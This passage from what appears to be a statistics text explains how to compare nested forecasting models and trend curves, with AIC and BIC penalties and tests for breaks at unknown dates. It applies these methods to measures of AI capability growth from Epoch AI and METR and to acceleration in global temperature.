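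Both tests start from ordinary differences in squared error, so the difficulty with nested models remains if the forecaster uses an expanding window. A moving window of fixed length avoids this difficulty because the estimation noise never vanishes, so the two models' errors never become identical. The tests then compare the models as estimated, including that noise.

Also in 2021, Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel asked how far ahead a forecast is worth making. At each horizon, they tested whether the forecast's MSFE is lower than the variance of the target around its mean. If it isn't, the forecaster could do as well by always predicting the mean. Comparing a forecast with the sample mean raises a version of the nested-model problem, so they modified the Diebold–Mariano test.

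A forecaster can apply such a test at h = 1, then h = 2, and so on, stopping at the first horizon where the forecast doesn't significantly beat the mean. Testing in this order requires no correction for the number of tests. If the forecast is useless from five quarters onward, the forecaster can overstate how far ahead it is useful only by wrongly rejecting the null at h = 5, which happens 5% of the time with a valid 5% test. But the forecaster may well stop too early, because the test is already losing power before h = 5.

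Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to professional forecasts of major economic variables, collected by Consensus Economics, and found little information in the forecasts beyond two to four quarters ahead. If the same is true of the inflation models, choosing between them at eight quarters hardly matters, because average past inflation would predict about as well as either.

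## Comparing nested trend curves that fit alike and forecast differently

The forecasts of two nested trend curves move apart as the horizon lengthens, because their predictors are functions of time that keep growing after the data end. Two curves that fit the past almost equally well can therefore give very different forecasts. In most of the examples so far, the forecasts of two nested models moved closer together at longer horizons because both approached the mean of the series.

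The simplest pair is a straight line and a quadratic:

smaller model: y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

larger model: y(t) = a + bt + ct² + e(t)

The added predictor is t². AIC and BIC measure how much it improves the fit to past data, and there a steeper line can imitate most of the curve. After the data end, the line can no longer adjust. If the sample covers T evenly spaced periods, the forecasts of the two fitted curves s periods after its end differ by

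c × (s² + Ts + T²/6)

When s is much larger than T, this is close to cs².

Suppose we have 100 months of data, independent errors with a variance of 1, and an F statistic of 3 for t². The estimated c is about 0.00023. AIC is lower for the quadratic by about 1 point, BIC is lower for the line by about 1.6, and the squared gap between the two curves averages only 0.03 over the sample. The table shows what happens after the sample ends. Its last column shows how much a wrong or noisy curvature adds to the MSFE when the true c has a signal strength λ of 1.

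| Months after the end of the data | Gap between the forecasts (F = 3) | Added to MSFE (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 68 |

At λ = 1, the break-even point, the two curves forecast equally well on average. The squared error from leaving out the curvature and the squared error from estimating it both grow with the square of the bracket in the formula, so the break-even point and the best averaging weight are the same at every horizon. Only the squared error from a wrong choice changes, rising from an average of 0.01 within the sample to 8.5 at 100 months after it ends.

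All of this assumes that one of the two curves is the true trend and will remain so, which is harder to believe the further ahead the forecast goes.

### A break at an unknown date

A straight line is also nested in a line that bends at some date τ:

y(t) = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

If the forecaster knows τ in advance, perhaps because a law changed that month, d is one added coefficient and the ordinary F-test applies. But usually the forecaster tries many dates and keeps the one with the lowest SSR. If the true trend is straight, τ has no true value, and the search finds the date where the noise looks most like a bend.

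The ordinary critical value does not account for this search. With independent errors and a large sample, searching the middle 70 percent of the dates at the 5 percent level would find a significant bend in a truly straight trend almost 20 percent of the time. Raising the critical value of F from 3.84 to about 6.4 brings the rate back to 5 percent. In 1993 Donald Andrews developed a test of this kind, which compares the largest F across all the candidate dates with critical values calculated for that maximum.

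The search also affects AIC. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) derives the correct penalty for the break date, which is the usual 2 points if the line bends but stays connected and 6 points if the line jumps to a new level.

The difference comes from how precisely the data determine the date. Moving a bend by a month hardly changes the curve, so its estimated date behaves like an ordinary coefficient, whereas a jump moved by a month has one observation on the wrong side of it. Near a jump's true date, the log-likelihood behaves like a random walk that drifts downward as the candidate date moves away in either direction. The search picks the date where the log-likelihood is highest, and that peak partly reflects noise that won't recur in new data.

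A bend adds a change in slope and a date to a straight line, which together raise the AIC penalty by 4. With that penalty, by the same large-sample calculation, AIC would add a useless bend about 17 percent of the time, close to its usual rate for one useless predictor. A jump adds a change in level, a change in slope and a date, which together raise the penalty by 10 instead of the 6 that a simple count of coefficients gives.

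Ordinary BIC adds a penalty of ln n for each of these parameters. With fewer than 28 observations, its penalty for a jump is below 10, so BIC penalizes a jump less than the corrected AIC does. Nakajima and Ninomiya assume that observations are independent and that the true trend has breaks, so their penalties are only a guide for a short, autocorrelated series that may have no break.

Nakajima and Ninomiya also reanalyzed a published study of new COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom, which had fitted a trend with several jumps. Under their criterion, some of the jumps appeared to be only bends. This matters for a forecast made soon after a break, because the forecast starts from a different level if the break is a jump than if it is a bend.

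### Have AI capabilities accelerated?

Researchers who measure AI progress have to choose among such curves with very little data. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale
- the logarithm of the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems
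- an index of results on several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

By default, each observation is an AI model that beat every earlier one when it came out. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares, with t in years:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |
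| Piecewise linear | A straight line or a line with one break, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models are systems that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

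The straight line is nested in several of these curves, but the curves aren't all nested in one another, so a series of F-tests couldn't rank them. Epoch AI used BIC only to decide whether the piecewise curve should have a break, and compared the eight curves by their forecasts from an expanding window. It measured the root mean squared error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and decided in advance to use six months as the main horizon.

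Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The reasoning split performed best across those three. It showed a one-off jump in capability, then progress two to three times as fast as for other models. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line was best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

Epoch AI then checked whether the ranking depended on individual observations. It dropped each one in turn, or each consecutive tenth of the data in the versions with daily values. It added any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these trials to a set of best-performing curves. For each measure that showed acceleration, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It describes the check as approximate. Dropping one observation shows whether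 the result depends on a single release, but not how much the result might have changed with another set of releases.

The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, because the acceleration appears in three measures and with four ways of preparing the data. But the measures aren't independent, since they all draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training.

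The evidence for the reasoning split is weaker. The first ECI forecasts used data up to June 2024, before any reasoning model existed. A forecaster then couldn't have estimated the second line or known it would be needed, so the curve benefits from hindsight.

A six-month test also provides little evidence about forecasts much further ahead. By the formula above, the gap between a line and a quadratic fitted to four years of data is seven times as large four years ahead as it is six months ahead. Curves that are close together at the horizon Epoch AI could test may therefore be far apart at the horizon that interests most readers.

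The estimated date of the break also depends on whether the model allows a jump or only a connected bend. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A jump when those models arrived could explain the gap. Epoch AI puts the later trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. If the index jumped by about 3 points in September 2024 and then grew at the faster rate, the new trend line, extended backward, would cross the old one in April. A forecaster who allowed only a connected bend would then date the change too early.

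Newer results raise the possibility of another break. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models, but they caution that this is one data point. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on the company's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The cause is uncertain, and outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

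A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, argues instead that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company's trend had one break, and the overall record followed whichever company was ahead.

Record scores can accelerate even when no company's progress does. If two companies each improve along a straight line and the faster one starts behind, the best score bends upward when the faster one takes the lead. A curve fitted to the records can't distinguish this bend from a real acceleration, but fitting each company's models separately can show whether either company sped up.

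### METR's time horizon

METR's "time horizon" is the length of a task, not a forecast horizon. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) define it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models when they wrote. They found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, this trend is a straight line if the doubling time is constant and curves upward if the doubling time shrinks.

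A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tests whether the data can distinguish between different trends in AI ability. Its Bayesian model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans. Ability follows one of four trends over time: a line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off.

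The author compared the trends by how well they predicted results left out of the estimation, a Bayesian relative of the cross-validation described earlier. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the author judged that all four fit equally well. The forecasts were very different. These are the average dates on which the time horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95 percent intervals:

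| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The levelling-off curve almost never reaches either mark. The average dates from the line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for the one-month mark and by 31 months for the 125-year mark. The author chose the 125-year mark because some forecasters associate it with AI that can automate coding.

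Each interval is calculated as if its trend were correct. A forecaster who isn't sure of the trend needs a wider range. For these three curves, that range runs from mid-2028 to late 2033, and it has no upper limit if progress might level off. The author also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model includes no error in the human task times.

After readers pointed out that METR's data went back to 2019, the author refitted the curves to all of it, and their scores then differed by at most about 3 points. The longer record didn't help because it contains a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

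Changing the level of the time horizon shifts the forecast date less under a curved trend than under a straight one. The reanalysis also calculates dates for a stricter standard, an 80 percent chance of success on a randomly chosen task of a given length. Using this standard delays the 125-year mark by 25 months under the linear trend but by only 12 under the quadratic, because the horizon grows faster under an accelerating trend. In replies to the post, people who work with METR disputed the size of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

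In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) later allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14 percent. Errors in the task times therefore have little effect on the estimated slope, unless they grow systematically with the length of the task.

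Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. An AI whose ability improved at a constant rate would appear to speed up as it passed through the easy range and slow down afterward. A significant t² term in a model of the logarithm of the time horizon might therefore come from the mix of tasks.

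The ECI has a similar weakness. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. This assumption helps determine the spacing of the scale, and a different spacing could change whether a trend looks straight or curved.

The scale on which errors are minimized can reverse the forecast. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they minimized errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm, so comparing errors on the original scale favors their curve. They acknowledge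 that the two aren't directly comparable and that they measured the errors only on the data used for fitting.

An S-shaped curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling when growth starts to slow, so the fit implied that the time horizon would never exceed twice its June 2025 level. An exponential trend that doubled every four months would pass that ceiling by October 2025. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The S-shaped curve made the worst forecast even though it fit the data best by far.

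The update doesn't settle the choice between a line and a quadratic, because their forecasts for 2026 are still close together. More data may not help as much as it should. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A longer record: global temperature

A long series can settle whether a trend is curved. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tested whether global warming has sped up, using 672 months of data from 1970 to 2025 in each of five temperature datasets. The tests compared a straight line with a quadratic and with a gentler curve that adds t ln t to the line instead of t². All the models also included El Niño and the sunspot number, which explain some of the variation around the trend.

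BIC favored the quadratic over the line by 41 to 106 points, depending on the dataset. With 672 observations, AIC penalizes the extra coefficient by 4.5 points less than BIC does, so AIC must favor the quadratic by about 45 to 110 points. But these margins greatly exaggerate the evidence because the errors are correlated, since a warm month tends to follow a warm month.

Vera-Valdés corrected the tests for autocorrelated errors by using Newey–West standard errors, with a bandwidth of 15 to 18 months, and then simulating the critical values from artificial data with a straight trend and errors autocorrelated like those in each dataset. The 5% critical value for t rose from 1.96 to about 2.5 or 2.6. The t statistics for the quadratic term ranged from 3.39 to 5.50, so the curvature was still significant in all five datasets.

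Comparing those t statistics with the BIC leads suggests that autocorrelation makes the true variance of the curvature coefficient about four times what the ordinary formula gives, so the 672 months contain about as much information as 168 independent observations. For the smallest lead of 41 points, ordinary BIC implies odds of about 800 million to 1 in favor of the quadratic. Using the effective sample size in both parts of BIC, as described for longer horizons, reduces the odds to roughly 30 to 1, which still favors the quadratic but leaves room for reasonable doubt.

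Whether the quadratic term is significant also depends on the other predictors. When El Niño and sunspots were left out, their effects became part of the error, and the quadratic term was significant in only three of the five datasets.

To find when the acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés also repeated the test on 432 samples, all starting in 1970 and each ending a month later than the last. The critical value came from a bootstrap of the largest t statistic across all the samples, which corrects for the repeated testing. With the gentler curve, acceleration first became significant in samples ending in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024 for three datasets, and never for the other two. Without the correction, those three dates would have been six to seven and a half years earlier.

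The same study proves that, with enough data, a test for breaks will almost certainly find one in a smoothly accelerating trend that has none. The test compares one straight line with two separate lines, and two lines always fit a smooth curve better than one. A significant break is therefore evidence that the rate was not constant, but not that anything happened on the estimated date. This applies equally to the dates proposed for the acceleration in AI.

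The distinction affects the forecast because a line with a break keeps its new slope forever, while a quadratic continues to steepen. Even among smooth curves, 56 years of data leave a good deal of uncertainty. Once the straight trend is removed, t² and t ln t have a correlation of 0.97 over the sample, so testing one is nearly the same as testing the other. Their forecasts still differ:

| Curve | Warming rate in 2025, °C per decade | Warming rate in 2050, °C per decade | Temperature in 2050, °C above 1850–1900 |
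|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 | – |
| t ln t | 0.25–0.28 | 0.27–0.31 | 1.96–2.16 |
| Quadratic | 0.28–0.32 | 0.35–0.42 | 2.18–2.38 |

Across the five datasets, the quadratic's BIC is 8 to 22 points better than the gentler curve's, though autocorrelation again exaggerates the difference. The 95 percent confidence bands for the two forecasts overlap at every date up to 2050.

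Vera-Valdés also estimated the power of t from the data. It was well above 2 in all five datasets, and in one it reached the highest value allowed. In the other four, the resulting temperatures for 2050 ranged from 2.50 to 3.48 °C. Vera-Valdés calls all these figures extrapolations rather than forecasts, since a function of time contains no information about future emissions.
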